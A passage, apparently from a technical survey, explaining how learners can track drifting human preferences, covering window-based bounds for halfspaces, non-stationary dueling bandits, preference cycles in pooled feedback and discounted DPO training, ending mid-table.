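The table applies these formulas to a rule with $d = 100$, ignoring constants and logarithms.

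| Target error | Tolerable drift per clean label | Window | Tolerable drift per noisy label | Window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1 in 2,500 | 500 | 1 in 12,500 | 2,500 |
| 10% | 1 in 10,000 | 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 5% | 1 in 40,000 | 2,000 | 1 in 800,000 | 40,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 1 in 100,000,000 | 1,000,000 |

In every case, the drift over one window equals the target error. With a 10% target and noisy labels, for example, the rule changes on 10% of examples in the time it takes to collect 10,000 labels. A learner can therefore keep up if it collects enough labels to learn the rule from scratch before the rule changes by more than the target error.

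The constants make a large difference. *Learning with a Drifting Target Concept* (Hanneke, Kanade and Yang, 2015) restates Helmbold and Long's theorem, which requires the current rule to disagree with the past rules in the window on an average of at most $\varepsilon/24$ of examples. For a 10% error and a window of 1,000 clean labels, that allows a drift of only 1 in 120,000, a twelfth of the drift in the table. The theorem also requires a window longer than 1,000 labels.

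### Drift per label and drift per year

As in the regret bounds, the limit is on drift per label, not per year. With $d = 100$ and a target error of 10%, a developer who collects 10,000 noisy labels a year can tolerate people changing their verdicts on 10% of requests each year. With a million labels a year, the developer can tolerate that much change every three or four days.

Helmbold and Long suggest that this may be the more useful way to read their results. They give the example of a factory whose machines slowly slip out of alignment, producing more and more defective goods. Inspecting a product may be expensive or even destroy it, so the manager wants to know how rarely it is safe to inspect.

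The calculation assumes that labels arrive steadily. If the developer collects a million labels in January and none for the rest of the year, the system will be accurate in January, but by December its newest label will be eleven months old. It also assumes that the labels are independent, so a thousand judgments from one person are worth less than one judgment each from a thousand people.

### Why no learner can do much better

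Helmbold and Long proved that for halfspaces, even a learner with unlimited computing power can't tolerate drift of a higher order than $\varepsilon^2/d$. To explain why, they imagine a water truck driving along a dusty road. The truck is equally likely to be spraying water or empty, and the learner has to predict whether randomly chosen points on the road are wet. Points ahead of the truck are dry. The learner has to guess at the first point behind the truck, and then finds out from that point whether the truck is spraying.

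Now suppose there are 100 topics instead of the road, and users ask about each equally often. In each topic, people may or may not be changing their minds. The learner is given how far any change would have gone by now, but not whether it is happening. At a drift rate of 1 in 10,000, people's verdicts are in doubt on 10% of requests after 1,000 labels. Only about 50 of those labels were for requests that were in doubt at the time, and about 60 of the 100 topics have had no such label. In those topics, the learner can do no better than chance on the doubtful requests, so its overall error is about 3%.

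In general, the error in this example peaks after $\sqrt{d/\Delta}$ labels, at a level proportional to $\sqrt{d\Delta}$. Both quantities match those of the window method up to a constant factor. Weighting old labels differently, such as with a discount factor, could therefore improve the constant but not the rate.

No learner can keep its error below $\varepsilon$ if the drift rate exceeds $e^4 \varepsilon^2/n$, where $n$ is the number of features and $\varepsilon$ is at most about 0.135. With 100 features and a target error of 10%, the limit is about 1 in 180. The highest drift rate at which Helmbold and Long can guarantee that error is more than 600 times lower, so the theory determines how the tolerable rate depends on $\varepsilon$ and $n$ much better than it determines the rate itself.

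Later work removed the remaining logarithmic factors. *The Complexity of Learning According to Two Models of a Drifting Environment* (Long, 1999) showed that, with a more elaborate prediction method, a learner can tolerate drift of order $\varepsilon^2/d$ with clean labels and needs only about $d/\varepsilon$ labels before the guarantee takes effect. For noisy labels, *On the Complexity of Learning from Drifting Distributions* (Barve and Long, 1996) proved that tolerable drift is at most of order $\varepsilon^3/d$, and Long's 1999 paper showed that a learner can tolerate drift of that order.

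### What counts as drift

So far, only the rule has changed. *Tracking a Drifting Concept in a Changing Environment* (1998) lets the questions change slowly too, and describes a general method that handles both kinds of change with an error within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. Changes in the questions can cause errors even if people's preferences are stable, because the learner may know little about the new questions. Barve and Long found that with clean labels and a fixed rule, any learner that fits all its past labels can cope with changes in the questions of up to about $\varepsilon^2/d$ per label.

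Some changes do no harm. Mohri and Muñoz Medina (2012), in *New Analysis and Algorithm for Learning with Drifting Distributions*, count a change as drift only if it affects how well some rule the system could choose performs. In their example, the points in a plane move almost entirely to a new region, but all the rules look only at the horizontal position, which has the same distribution as before. This change is nearly the largest possible by the usual measure but zero by theirs. Similarly, a rule that judges answers only by their length is unaffected if users move to new topics, as long as the lengths and people's views about them stay the same.

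Predictable drift can also be easier to follow than these worst-case bounds suggest, because the bounds have to cover a target that can change direction at any time. Mohri and Muñoz Medina mention improved results by Freund and Mansour for drift at a constant rate.

### Choosing the window without knowing the drift

Both formulas for the best window contain $\Delta$, which the developer usually doesn't know. For clean labels, Hanneke and colleagues found a way to choose the window from the data. In a window of $m$ labels, the current rule disagrees with up to about $\Delta m^2/2$ of them. At the ideal length, $m = \sqrt{d/\Delta}$, this equals $d/2$ labels, whatever the drift rate. The learner can therefore extend the window back as long as some rule in its set disagrees with no more than about $d$ labels in that window and in every shorter one.

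The window becomes very long when preferences are stable, and it soon excludes most older labels after an abrupt change. Up to logarithmic factors, the guarantee is as good as if the learner had known the drift rate in advance, even when that rate varies. However, the proof allows at least $145d$ disagreements, or 14,500 for $d = 100$, so a practical version would need a much lower threshold.

The method doesn't work with noisy labels, because noise causes disagreements even without drift. If one label in five is wrong, the correct rule will disagree with about 100 of the last 500 labels. Mazzetto and Upfal handle noise by comparing windows of recent labels. Their learner starts with the latest label and keeps doubling the window as long as the shorter and longer windows give similar error rates for every rule in the set. When the error rates for any rule differ by more than noise could plausibly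 explain, it stops and uses the shorter window.

Suppose a learner is estimating what share of people like blunt answers. If 60% of the last 1,000 people did, and 59% of the last 2,000, the learner doubles the sample again and checks the last 4,000. If only 40% of those did, opinion must have changed, and the learner uses the last 2,000. With a million labels, one per person, this takes at most about 20 comparisons. The learner never estimates the drift rate, which is often impossible when each version of people's preferences provides only one label. Its error is still within a constant factor of the error it could guarantee if the drift were known in advance, apart from a very small extra term.

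Hanneke and colleagues also show that the total number of mistakes can grow more slowly than the number of rounds if the sum of all the changes $\Delta_t$ does too. For some simple sets of rules, including halfspaces in the plane, this condition is also necessary. It is the counterpart of the condition on the variation budget. The condition holds, for example, if people reverse all their preferences after 1, 2, 4, 8 rounds and so on, which makes only 20 reversals in the first million rounds.

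### Asking for fewer labels

A chatbot receives far more requests than people could label, so it helps to label only the informative ones. Hanneke and colleagues give a method for halfspaces that requests labels only for examples near the current estimate of the boundary, where predictions are uncertain. This band narrows as the estimate improves.

The learner needs labels for only a share $\sqrt{d\Delta}$ of examples, up to logarithmic factors, to achieve an error rate of the same order as if every example were labeled. With $d = 100$ and drift $\Delta$ of 1 in 10,000 per example, that share is 10%, or about 100 labels per window of 1,000 examples.

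The logarithmic factor is about 10 here, though, which cancels the whole saving. If drift is 10,000 times slower, the share is 0.1% and the factor is about 50, so the learner requests labels for about 5% of examples, ignoring constants. The theorem also assumes clean labels and examples spread evenly in all directions. A more general method from Hanneke and colleagues keeps a list of all rules that are still plausible and requests a label whenever those rules would label an example differently. The number of labels it saves depends on how quickly such examples become rare.

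### The cost of computation

The window method requires finding the rule that disagrees with the fewest labels, which can take exponential time. Finding a halfspace that fits every label in a set is much easier, if one exists. Helmbold and Long therefore draw small random samples from the window, hoping that some contain no outdated labels, fit a rule to each, and keep the rule that does best on the whole window. This is fast, but it reduces tolerable drift to order $\varepsilon^2/d^2$, a drop of another factor of 100 when $d = 100$.

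For the evenly spread examples described above, Hanneke and colleagues achieve an error of about $\sqrt{d\Delta}$ in reasonable time. The best earlier efficient method had an error of about $(d\Delta)^{1/4}$. If $d = 100$ and the drift $\Delta$ is 1 in 10,000, these formulas give errors of 10% and 32%.

Noise makes the problem harder by an amount that depends on the kind of noise. *Efficiently Learning Drifting Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (Ma, Cao and colleagues, 2026) studies labels that are wrong at random with probability at most $\eta$, where $\eta$ is below one half. With unlimited computing time, the excess error is only of order $\sqrt{d\Delta/(1-2\eta)}$. If one label in five is wrong, the tolerable drift for a 10% error falls from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 17,000, compared with 1 in 100,000 in the table.

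This is because a rule close to the correct one disagrees with it on only a few examples. On all the others, a wrong label counts equally against both rules, so it doesn't affect the comparison. The cube root applies when the noise has no such limit. The best rule may then disagree on many examples with another rule that is nearly as good, so much more of the noise affects the comparison. The cube root is the safer assumption for human preferences because people are almost evenly split on some questions, where $\eta$ is therefore close to one half.

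Ma and colleagues also developed the first efficient method with a useful guarantee for learning drifting halfspaces from noisy labels. They assume that every example is at least a distance $\gamma$ from the boundary. Their learner works in periods of $\Delta^{-2/3}$ labels, up to a logarithmic factor. It uses the first half of each period to adjust the weights step by step, and the second half to choose the best of the resulting rules. It then predicts with that rule in the next period.

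Its error is at most about $\eta + \Delta^{1/3}/\gamma$, which again depends on the cube root of the drift rate $\Delta$, even though the noise is random. With unlimited computing time, $\Delta^{1/2}$ is possible instead. At a drift rate of one in a million, $\Delta^{1/3}$ is 1% and $\Delta^{1/2}$ is 0.1%.

Fast methods may be unable to beat the cube root. Ma and colleagues construct a case in which a third of the labels are wrong and the rule starts to change in a random direction shortly before the end. They prove that no test based on low-degree polynomials can reliably detect the change. Such tests cover a broad class of known algorithms, so the proof is strong evidence for this limit, though it doesn't rule out every fast algorithm.

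### From simple rules to large neural networks

The window argument doesn't require convexity, so in principle it covers neural networks. Helmbold and Long noted in 1994 that their upper bounds extend to networks with a single numerical output, if one replaces the VC dimension with a similar measure for numerical functions. The difficulty is that $d$ is large. *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks* (2017) shows that $d$ grows roughly as $WL \log W$ for a common type of network with $W$ adjustable parameters and $L$ layers.

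Even if $d$ were only equal to the number of parameters, a model with a billion parameters could keep its error at 10% only if drift stayed below about one in a trillion per noisy label. Its window would have to contain 100 billion labels, or about a dozen from every person alive. Bounds designed for transformers, the networks behind current language models, don't help much. *VC Dimension and Expressivity of Real-Valued Transformers* (2026) derives an error bound of order $n^2/\sqrt{N}$ for inputs of length $n$ and $N$ training examples. For inputs of 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words), the bound falls below 100% only after a trillion examples.

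Real networks do far better than these worst-case bounds suggest. *Generalizability of Neural Networks Minimizing Empirical Risk Based on Expressive Ability* (2025) points out that VC theory would require more training examples than parameters, yet networks with more parameters than examples often work well on new data. The bounds allow for every rule a network could represent, but training heavily favours some of them. The tiny drift rates above therefore can't be used to predict when a language model would lose track of preferences. Nor can the lower bounds, since they apply to specific sets of rules and to drift chosen to be as hard to track as possible.

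Researchers have looked for measures of complexity that describe trained networks better. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) counts the internal features a language model actually uses, about 10,000 in the small models it examines. This gives a meaningful but weak guarantee for GPT-2 Small, an error of at most 14.8 bits per token, compared with 15.6 for random guessing and 7.4 in practice. According to *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks* (2025), other meaningful bounds for large language models apply to compressed versions of the models, not necessarily to the originals. None of these results is about drift. If we nevertheless put $d = 10{,}000$ into the formula for noisy labels, the tolerable drift at a 10% error is 1 in 10 million, with a window of a million labels.

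This theory, like the regret bounds, fits much better if the developer freezes the language model and retrains only a final layer that scores its answers. A layer that accepts or rejects answers according to a weighted sum of fixed features is a halfspace. *Differentiable Fuzzy Inference Layer* (2026) gives the example of a language model with 3,584 such features. Ignoring constants again, a 10% error would allow drift of about 1 in 360,000 per clean label, or 1 in 3.6 million per noisy label with a window of about 360,000 labels. These limits no longer hold if the developer also trains the rest of the model, because its millions of parameters then dominate $d$. But if the model stays frozen and people begin to care about something its features don't capture, reweighting those features may not be enough to follow the new preference, however many labels the developer collects.

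## What changes when people only say which of two answers they prefer?

The learners described so far receive a loss, a gradient or a correct label in each round. Pairwise comparisons, the usual form of human feedback, give less information, since a person who prefers answer A to answer B may love both or dislike both. Researchers study how to learn from these comparisons as the dueling bandit problem. In a bandit problem, a learner finds out only about the options it tries.

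### Dueling bandits

In each round, the learner shows a person two of $K$ options and sees only which one wins. An option could be a style of answer or a version of a chatbot. The chance that option $i$ beats option $j$ in round $t$ is $P_t(i,j)$, which may change from round to round. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats every other option at least half the time. Dynamic regret compares both of the options shown, $i_t$ and $j_t$, with the Condorcet winner $w_t$ of the same round:

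$$R^{\text{dynamic}}_T = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{\left(P_t(w_t, i_t) - \frac{1}{2}\right) + \left(P_t(w_t, j_t) - \frac{1}{2}\right)}{2}$$

If the winner beats a rival 70% of the time, showing the two together adds 0.1 to the regret, and showing the rival next to itself adds 0.2. No round can add more than 0.5. Showing the winner next to itself adds nothing, but it also provides no information, so learning requires some regret. The learner never observes its regret, because one option wins even if both are poor.

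In *Optimal and Efficient Dynamic Regret Algorithms for Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits*, Saha and Gupta (2021) have two copies of a standard bandit algorithm play against each other. Each copy chooses one of the two options shown and earns a reward if its option wins. It gives every option a weight, picks options with higher weights more often, and raises an option's weight when it wins. After every round it also adds a small share of the total weight to each option, so an option that has long been losing can recover quickly when preferences change.

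If preferences stay constant within each of $S$ stretches of time, the lowest achievable regret is of order $\sqrt{SKT}$. If a variation budget $V_T$ instead limits how much the chances of winning change, it is of order $V_T^{1/3} K^{1/3} T^{2/3}$. Both rates hold up to logarithmic factors. Learners that get a numerical rating of one option per round achieve the same rates, so by these measures comparisons are no worse than ratings.

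But the developer has to know $S$ or $V_T$ to tune the algorithm. If $S$ is unknown, the guarantee weakens to $S\sqrt{KT}$. With 10 options, 100 stretches and a million rounds, the bound on regret per round rises from about 3% to 32%, ignoring constants and logarithms.

### Which changes matter

Counting every change can make a problem look much harder than it is. Kleine Buening and Saha (2022), in *ANACONDA*, give an example in which option 1 always has a 55% chance of beating each of options 2 and 3. Option 2 always beats option 3 in odd rounds and always loses to it in even rounds. Preferences change every round, so both $S$ and $V_T$ are about as large as $T$, and the bounds above guarantee nothing. Yet a learner can ignore these changes and keep showing option 1.

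The ANACONDA algorithm has regret of order $K\sqrt{ST}$ up to logarithmic factors, where $S$ now counts only the stretches between changes of winner. It doesn't need $S$ as an input. It compares random pairs of options and drops an option once another has beaten it by more than chance could explain. It also brings all options back for trial periods at random times, in case a dropped option has become the best. Long trials are rarer than short ones. Once it has dropped every option, it starts again, because this indicates that the winner has changed.

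Even a change of winner may be harmless. If a new winner leads by 0.1 for ten rounds and then falls back, a learner that keeps showing the old one adds only 1 to its regret. Kleine Buening and Saha therefore adapt a concept from ordinary bandits, the significant shift. An option has significant regret over $n$ rounds if showing it throughout would add at least $\sqrt{Kn}$ to the learner's regret, which is about how much the learner would build up anyway while learning preferences that never change. A significant shift occurs once every option has had significant regret over some stretch of rounds since the last such shift. Until then, the learner can keep showing at least one option without significant regret.

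With three options and 10,000 rounds, the threshold is about 173, or 1.7% per round. Ideally, a learner's regret would depend only on the number of significant shifts, and the learner wouldn't need to be given that number.

### When tracking is impossible

Suk and Agarwal (2023), in *When Can We Track Significant Preference Shifts in Dueling Bandits?*, proved that no learner can always achieve this, even if every round has a Condorcet winner. Their example has three options and two sets of preferences. The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is the chance that option $i$ beats option $j$:

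$$P^+ = \begin{pmatrix} \frac12 & \frac12+\epsilon & 1 \\ \frac12-\epsilon & \frac12 & \frac12+\epsilon \\ 0 & \frac12-\epsilon & \frac12 \end{pmatrix} \qquad P^- = \begin{pmatrix} \frac12 & \frac12-\epsilon & 0 \\ \frac12+\epsilon & \frac12 & \frac12-\epsilon \\ 1 & \frac12+\epsilon & \frac12 \end{pmatrix}$$

Here $\epsilon$ is less than $1/\sqrt{T}$. Under $P^+$, option 1 is the winner. It always beats option 3, while the other two contests are almost even. Under $P^-$, all the results are reversed, so option 3 is the winner. Before each round, a fair coin toss that the learner can't see decides whether $P^+$ or $P^-$ applies.

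If the learner shows options 1 and 3, option 1 is certain to win in half of the rounds and certain to lose in the other half, so the result looks like a fair coin toss. If it shows options 1 and 2, the chance that option 1 wins is equally likely to be $\frac12+\epsilon$ or $\frac12-\epsilon$, which averages to one half. The same is true of options 2 and 3. Every comparison therefore looks like a fair coin toss, and more data doesn't help.

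Option 2 is nevertheless safe, because it is never more than $\epsilon$ behind the winner. Showing it for a million rounds would add up to a regret of less than 1,000, which is below the threshold of about 1,732 for significant regret, so there is no significant shift. Options 1 and 3 each fall behind by 0.5 in half of the rounds, or 0.25 on average.

The learner can't find out which option is safe, because swapping the labels would leave its feedback unchanged. Suk and Agarwal prove that every learner has regret of at least $T/8$, or 0.125 per round, in some case of this kind. A simple argument gives a similar figure. If each of the three options is equally likely to be the safe one, two thirds of the options shown are unsafe on average. Each adds 0.25 to the regret, for a total of $T/6$.

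This is consistent with Saha and Gupta's bounds, which allow regret to grow in proportion to $T$ when total variation does. Preferences flip in about half of the rounds, and each flip switches the chance that option 1 beats option 3 between 0 and 1, so total variation is about $T/2$.

The difficulty comes from combining drift with comparisons. If preferences are fixed, a learner can achieve regret of order $\sqrt{KT}$ from comparisons whenever there is a Condorcet winner. If preferences drift but people give numerical ratings, the learner can track significant shifts without knowing how many there are.

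### Two conditions that make tracking possible

Suk and Agarwal also found conditions under which comparisons are enough. Write $\delta(i,j)$ for $P(i,j) - \frac12$, the margin by which $i$ beats $j$. Suppose the options have a ranking in every round, and take any three of them with $i$ ranked above $j$ and $j$ above $k$. Strong stochastic transitivity requires the margin between the top and bottom options to be at least as large as either of the other two:

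$$\delta(i,k) \ge \max\{\delta(i,j),\ \delta(j,k)\}$$

The stochastic triangle inequality requires it to be no larger than their sum:

$$\delta(i,k) \le \delta(i,j) + \delta(j,k)$$

The matrices above satisfy strong stochastic transitivity but not the triangle inequality, because two margins of $\epsilon$ can't add up to one half. Suk and Agarwal give a similar example that satisfies only the triangle inequality. There, the safe option narrowly loses to both other options in every round, and those two take turns beating each other with certainty. Regret again grows in proportion to $T$, so neither condition is enough by itself to prevent this.

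If both hold, then for the winner $w$ and any other two options $b$ and $c$,

$$\delta(w,c) \le 2\,\delta(w,b) + \delta(b,c)$$

So the learner doesn't have to know the current winner. If $b$ is safe, any option that does much worse than the winner must also lose clearly to $b$, so comparing options with $b$ is enough to find the bad ones. In the impossible example, when $b$ is option 2 and $c$ is option 3, the true margin is one half but the right-hand side is only $3\epsilon$.

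Under both conditions, ANACONDA's regret is of order $K\sqrt{ST}$, where $S$ counts only the stretches between significant shifts. Suk and Agarwal's algorithm, METASWIFT, improves this to $\sqrt{KST}$. It includes a current candidate in every comparison and replaces that candidate when another option has done clearly better than the recent candidates. Neither algorithm needs to know $S$.

Both bounds contain an extra factor of $\log^3 T$, about 2,600 for a million rounds, so they are a poor guide to the actual size of the error. Suk and Agarwal therefore ran simulations with 10 options and 50,000 rounds, in which each change shuffled the ranking. The table gives average regret per round.

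| Algorithm | No changes | Four changes |
|---|---|---|
| METASWIFT | 6.1% | 6.7% |
| ANACONDA | 9.7% | 10.7% |
| Interleaved filtering (assumes fixed preferences) | 0.3% | 28% |
| Random pairs | 37% | 37% |

Algorithms designed for changing preferences do much worse than the one designed for fixed preferences when nothing changes, but four changes are enough to make the fixed-preference algorithm perform very badly. The simulated preferences follow a Bradley-Terry model, which satisfies both conditions, so the results don't show how these algorithms perform when the conditions fail.

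### Pooled feedback

In the Bradley-Terry model, a one-point lead gives a margin of 23 percentage points and a two-point lead gives 38. These margins meet both conditions, since 38 is between 23 and 46, which is twice 23. The conditions also hold for any other scores, so they are reasonable for one person whose choices follow this model.

A group can violate them even if each member has a consistent ranking. Suppose answer 1 is formal, answer 2 is a joke and answer 3 is casual. Everyone currently prefers formal to casual, but half like the joke best and half like it least. The formal answer then always beats the casual one, while the joke ties with both. These are the preferences in $P^+$, apart from the tiny $\epsilon$. If fashion changes and everyone prefers casual to formal, the preferences become $P^-$.

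So pooled human feedback could produce the structure of the impossible example, although a fashion that changes at random with every comparison is far-fetched. The example also shows a weakness of measuring regret against the Condorcet winner, which makes the joke the safe choice even though half of the people like it least.

Pooling can also produce cycles. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) gives the classic case of three raters with the rankings $a \succ b \succ c$, $b \succ c \succ a$ and $c \succ a \succ b$. Two of the three raters prefer $a$ to $b$, two prefer $b$ to $c$, and two prefer $c$ to $a$. There is no Condorcet winner, so the regret defined above has no meaning. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to these votes gives all three options the same score and predicts a tie between every pair, although the raters split two to one on each.

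Drift can have the same effect. If the three rankings come from the same public at three different dates, the pooled data contain a cycle that did not exist at any one of those dates.

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences*, prove that a reward model can reproduce all the majority preferences only if those preferences contain no cycle. They also show that if at least three raters each rank the answers at random under a standard model, cycles become almost certain as the number of answers grows. With three raters, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists falls roughly as $1/\sqrt{n}$ for $n$ answers. This remains true if some answers are more popular than others, within fixed limits.

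Real raters agree more than the random model assumes. *TASTE* (2026), a dataset of designers' judgments of AI-generated graphics, tests for cycles on nine criteria. Random rankings would produce cycles in 21% of cases. The observed rate was at or below that level on every criterion, and significantly below it on four. This suggests a weak common ranking obscured by individual noise, with no sign of opposing factions. Cycles can therefore occur in pooled feedback, but the random model probably overestimates how common they are.

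Developers may also treat cycles as errors. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which filters preference data for reward models, corrects comparisons or gives them less weight if they form cycles that contradict a model checked against human-verified judgments. If those judgments are old, such a filter could remove early evidence that people have changed their minds.

### What to follow when there is no winner

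One alternative target is the Borda winner, the option most likely to beat an option drawn at random. It exists even when preferences form a cycle, though several options may tie. Reward models already use a similar criterion, since the option with the most wins gets the highest Bradley-Terry score when every pair has been compared equally often.

*Non-Stationary Dueling Bandits Under a Weighted Borda Criterion* (Suk and Agarwal, 2024) shows that a learner can track significant shifts in the Borda winner without knowing how many there are or assuming anything about the preferences. With $K$ options, $S$ stretches between shifts and $T$ rounds, its regret is of order $K^{1/3} S^{1/3} T^{2/3}$, the best possible rate up to logarithmic factors. For 10 options, 100 stretches and a million rounds, that is about 10% per round, whereas a rate of $\sqrt{SKT}$ would give about 3%. Learning is slower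 because estimating an option's average chance of winning requires comparing it with weak opponents too, and showing those opponents adds to the regret.

This result is compatible with the impossible example because the Borda criterion judges the options differently. Each of the three is about 1/6 behind the Borda winner on average, so none is safe, and a significant shift occurs about every 650 rounds. A drawback is that the Borda winner can depend on which other options are included. Adding several poor answers that lose only to answer A improves A's average, even if nobody's opinion of A changes.

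Another target is the von Neumann winner, a lottery over options that no single option beats more than half the time on average. In the cycle of three raters, it picks each answer a third of the time. Saha and Gupta note that their guarantee also holds against a lottery that changes from one stretch to the next, but the developer must again know the number of stretches. Kleine Buening and Saha's algorithm doesn't need that number, but they leave open the case where there is no Condorcet winner.

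Some recent methods for training language models aim for such a lottery by making models compete to produce the preferred answer. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, May 2026) adds a preference model that combines an ordinary score for each answer with a separate term for cycles. Compared with Bradley-Terry, this raised accuracy on a fixed test of preference judgments from 55.9% to 57.6% for a small model and from 70.1% to 71.0% for a larger one.

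Their training method treats alignment as a "time-varying game", but the variation comes from a training schedule, not from people changing their minds. The schedule initially emphasises the ordinary scores and gradually gives the cycles their full weight. Let $\pi_t$ be the language model at step $t$, and let $P_t(\pi, \pi_t)$ be the chance that an answer from another model $\pi$ beats one from $\pi_t$, according to the preference model used at that step. For some constant $C$, the regret bound is then

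$$\max_{\pi} \sum_{t=1}^{T} P_t(\pi, \pi_t) - \frac{T}{2} \le C\sqrt{T}$$

This is static regret, because the maximum is over a single model $\pi$ that stays the same for all $T$ steps. Huang and colleagues use it to show that, under one fixed, final set of preferences, the advantage any opponent could have over the average of all the models produced during training shrinks like $1/\sqrt{T}$.

The proof requires the preference model to approach the final preferences quickly enough. If people's preferences kept changing, this condition would fail, and the average would include models trained for outdated preferences. For example, an average error of 0.4 in the score differences could let an opponent win up to 60% of the time, no matter how long training continued.

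*Forgetting-Factor Regret for Online Zero-Sum Games* (2026) comes closer to handling preferences that both drift and form cycles. It studies two-player games whose payoffs keep changing, and uses a discount factor so that recent performance counts most. The error bounds depend on how much the payoffs and the equilibrium move, and the paper gives conditions under which the error shrinks to zero. But the algorithms need exact or estimated gradients of the payoffs, so the guarantees don't directly apply when people only choose between two answers.

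## Can language models be trained to follow drifting preferences?

Dueling bandit algorithms choose among a few options and adjust after every comparison. Developers of language models usually start from a stored set of comparisons instead. They can't ask people to redo the old comparisons, but they can decide how much weight to give each one. The simplest method for doing this modifies direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

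### How DPO works

Let $\pi(y|x)$ be the probability that the model gives answer $y$ to question $x$, and $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)$ the same probability for the reference model, usually the model as it was before this training. As in RLHF, the aim is a high average score $r$ minus a penalty for straying from the reference model. If $\tau$ is the strength of the penalty, the best possible model is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\tau}}{Z(x)}$$

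where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the score gives

$$r(x,y) = \tau \log \frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)} + \tau \log Z(x)$$

So a model's probabilities imply a score for every answer. The Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two scores, and $Z(x)$ cancels because it is the same for both answers. With $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one, the implied lead of the chosen answer is

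$$h = \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \tau \log \frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}$$

DPO trains the language model to minimise the sum of $-\log \sigma(h)$ over all comparisons, where $\sigma(h) = 1/(1+e^{-h})$. This is the same loss used to train a reward model, but the scores come from the language model itself.

With $\tau = 0.1$, a lead of one point means training has multiplied the odds of the chosen answer against the rejected one by $e^{10}$, or about 22,000. Small changes to token probabilities can produce this factor, because an answer's probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. For an answer of 100 tokens, raising each token's probability by about 10% is enough.

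### Discounting old comparisons

Non-stationary DPO (NS-DPO), which Son and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICML in 2025, attaches a date $t_i$ to each comparison and multiplies its loss by a discount factor $\gamma$ raised to its age:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \gamma^{\,T - t_i - 1} \log \sigma(h_i)$$

Here $T$ is the present step and $n$ is the number of comparisons. The newest comparisons, from step $T-1$, have a weight of 1, and $\gamma = 1$ gives ordinary DPO. The change adds almost no computation.

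For their theoretical guarantee, Son and colleagues set

$$\gamma = 1 - \sqrt{\frac{B_T}{dT}}$$

where $d$ is the number of adjustable parameters and $B_T$ is a variation budget, in this case an upper limit on the total distance that the best parameters travel. More drift calls for a lower discount factor, so that old comparisons lose weight faster. More parameters call for a higher one, because the learner needs more data to estimate them.

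With $B_T = 1$, $d = 8$ and $T = 100$, $\gamma$ is about 0.965, and a comparison loses half its weight in about 19 steps. If $B_T$ is 4, this takes about 9 steps.

In the earlier example, support for answer B jumps from 10% to 90% halfway through data collection, so the pooled data show an even split. If the collection lasts 100 steps and $\gamma = 0.965$, the older half of the data has only about 14% of the total weight, and the fitted chance of preferring B is 79%. This is much closer to the current 90%, but the old preferences still have some influence. A lower $\gamma$ would reduce that influence but add noise, the same trade-off as in choosing a window.

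### What the regret bound covers

Regret has a narrower meaning in this setting than in the online setting. It is the difference in average score, at the single moment $T$, between the trained model and the best model for the preferences of that moment. Son and colleagues prove that, with high probability and up to logarithmic factors, this difference is at most of order

$$d\, B_T^{1/2}\, n^{-1/4}$$

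If total drift $B_T$ stays the same, halving the bound takes 16 times as many comparisons. The bound approaches zero only if $B_T$ grows more slowly than $\sqrt{n}$. Under steady drift, $B_T$ grows in proportion to $n$, so the bound rises as data accumulate and guarantees nothing.

This summary is looser than the theorem behind it. Substituting the formula for $\gamma$ into the full inequality leaves two terms, of order $(dB_T/n)^{1/4}$ and $d(B_T/n)^{1/2}$. Both approach zero whenever $B_T$ grows more slowly than $n$ and level off under steady drift, which agrees with the earlier results for online learners.

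The theorem assumes that the developer knows the budget $B_T$. Because of the square root, a moderate mistake does limited harm, but if the true budget is 100 times the assumed one, old comparisons keep their weight about ten times too long. The data must also cover every time step and every relevant kind of answer.

The most restrictive assumption is that the model is log-linear, meaning the logarithm of an answer's probability is a weighted sum of fixed features plus a constant that depends on the question. This again covers only training a final layer on top of a frozen network, so evidence about whole language models has to come from experiments.

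### Experiments with simulated drift

Son and colleagues measured accuracy as the share of new comparisons in which the model's implied score was higher for the preferred answer. They did not have people judge the answers the trained models wrote.

The first experiment fits the theory exactly. It has eight parameters, 16 possible answers and 20 comparisons in each of 100 steps. The true parameters stay fixed for 33 steps, rotate by a quarter turn over the next 33, and then stay fixed again. NS-DPO was more than 80% accurate for every $\gamma$ between 0.5 and 0.97, clearly better than DPO.

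The parameters travel a distance of about 3.1 in this rotation, so the theoretical formula gives $\gamma \approx 0.94$, which is within the successful range. Using only the last 33 steps eventually worked about as well but took more training. A 10-step window slowed training further, and windows long enough to include many outdated comparisons reduced performance.

In the other experiments, Son and colleagues used Llama-2-7b-chat, a language model with 7 billion parameters, and trained a small set of added parameters to save computing power. One experiment used international surveys. The preferences came from American answers in the first 33 steps and from German, Japanese or Brazilian answers in the last 33, with a gradual transition between them. The researchers kept only answers whose popularity differed by at least 20 percentage points between the two countries. On questions outside the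 training data, NS-DPO was more than 60% accurate, compared with around 55% for methods that ignore time.

Putting the date in the prompt, so that the model could learn how preferences depend on it, did not meaningfully improve on ordinary DPO. One possible reason is that the test date was always later than any date in training, so the model had to extrapolate. NS-DPO avoids this by assuming that recent comparisons are the best guide to current preferences.

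To simulate abrupt drift, Son and colleagues labeled 10,000 comparisons with one reward model up to a certain step and with another from then on. They used $\gamma = 0.95$, which halves a comparison's weight about every 14 steps. The table shows how much this weighting shifts influence towards the new preferences.

| Switch at step | Share of comparisons with new labels | Share of weight with $\gamma = 0.95$ |
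|---|---|---|
| 51 | 50% | 93% |
| 66 | 35% | 84% |
| 81 | 20% | 65% |

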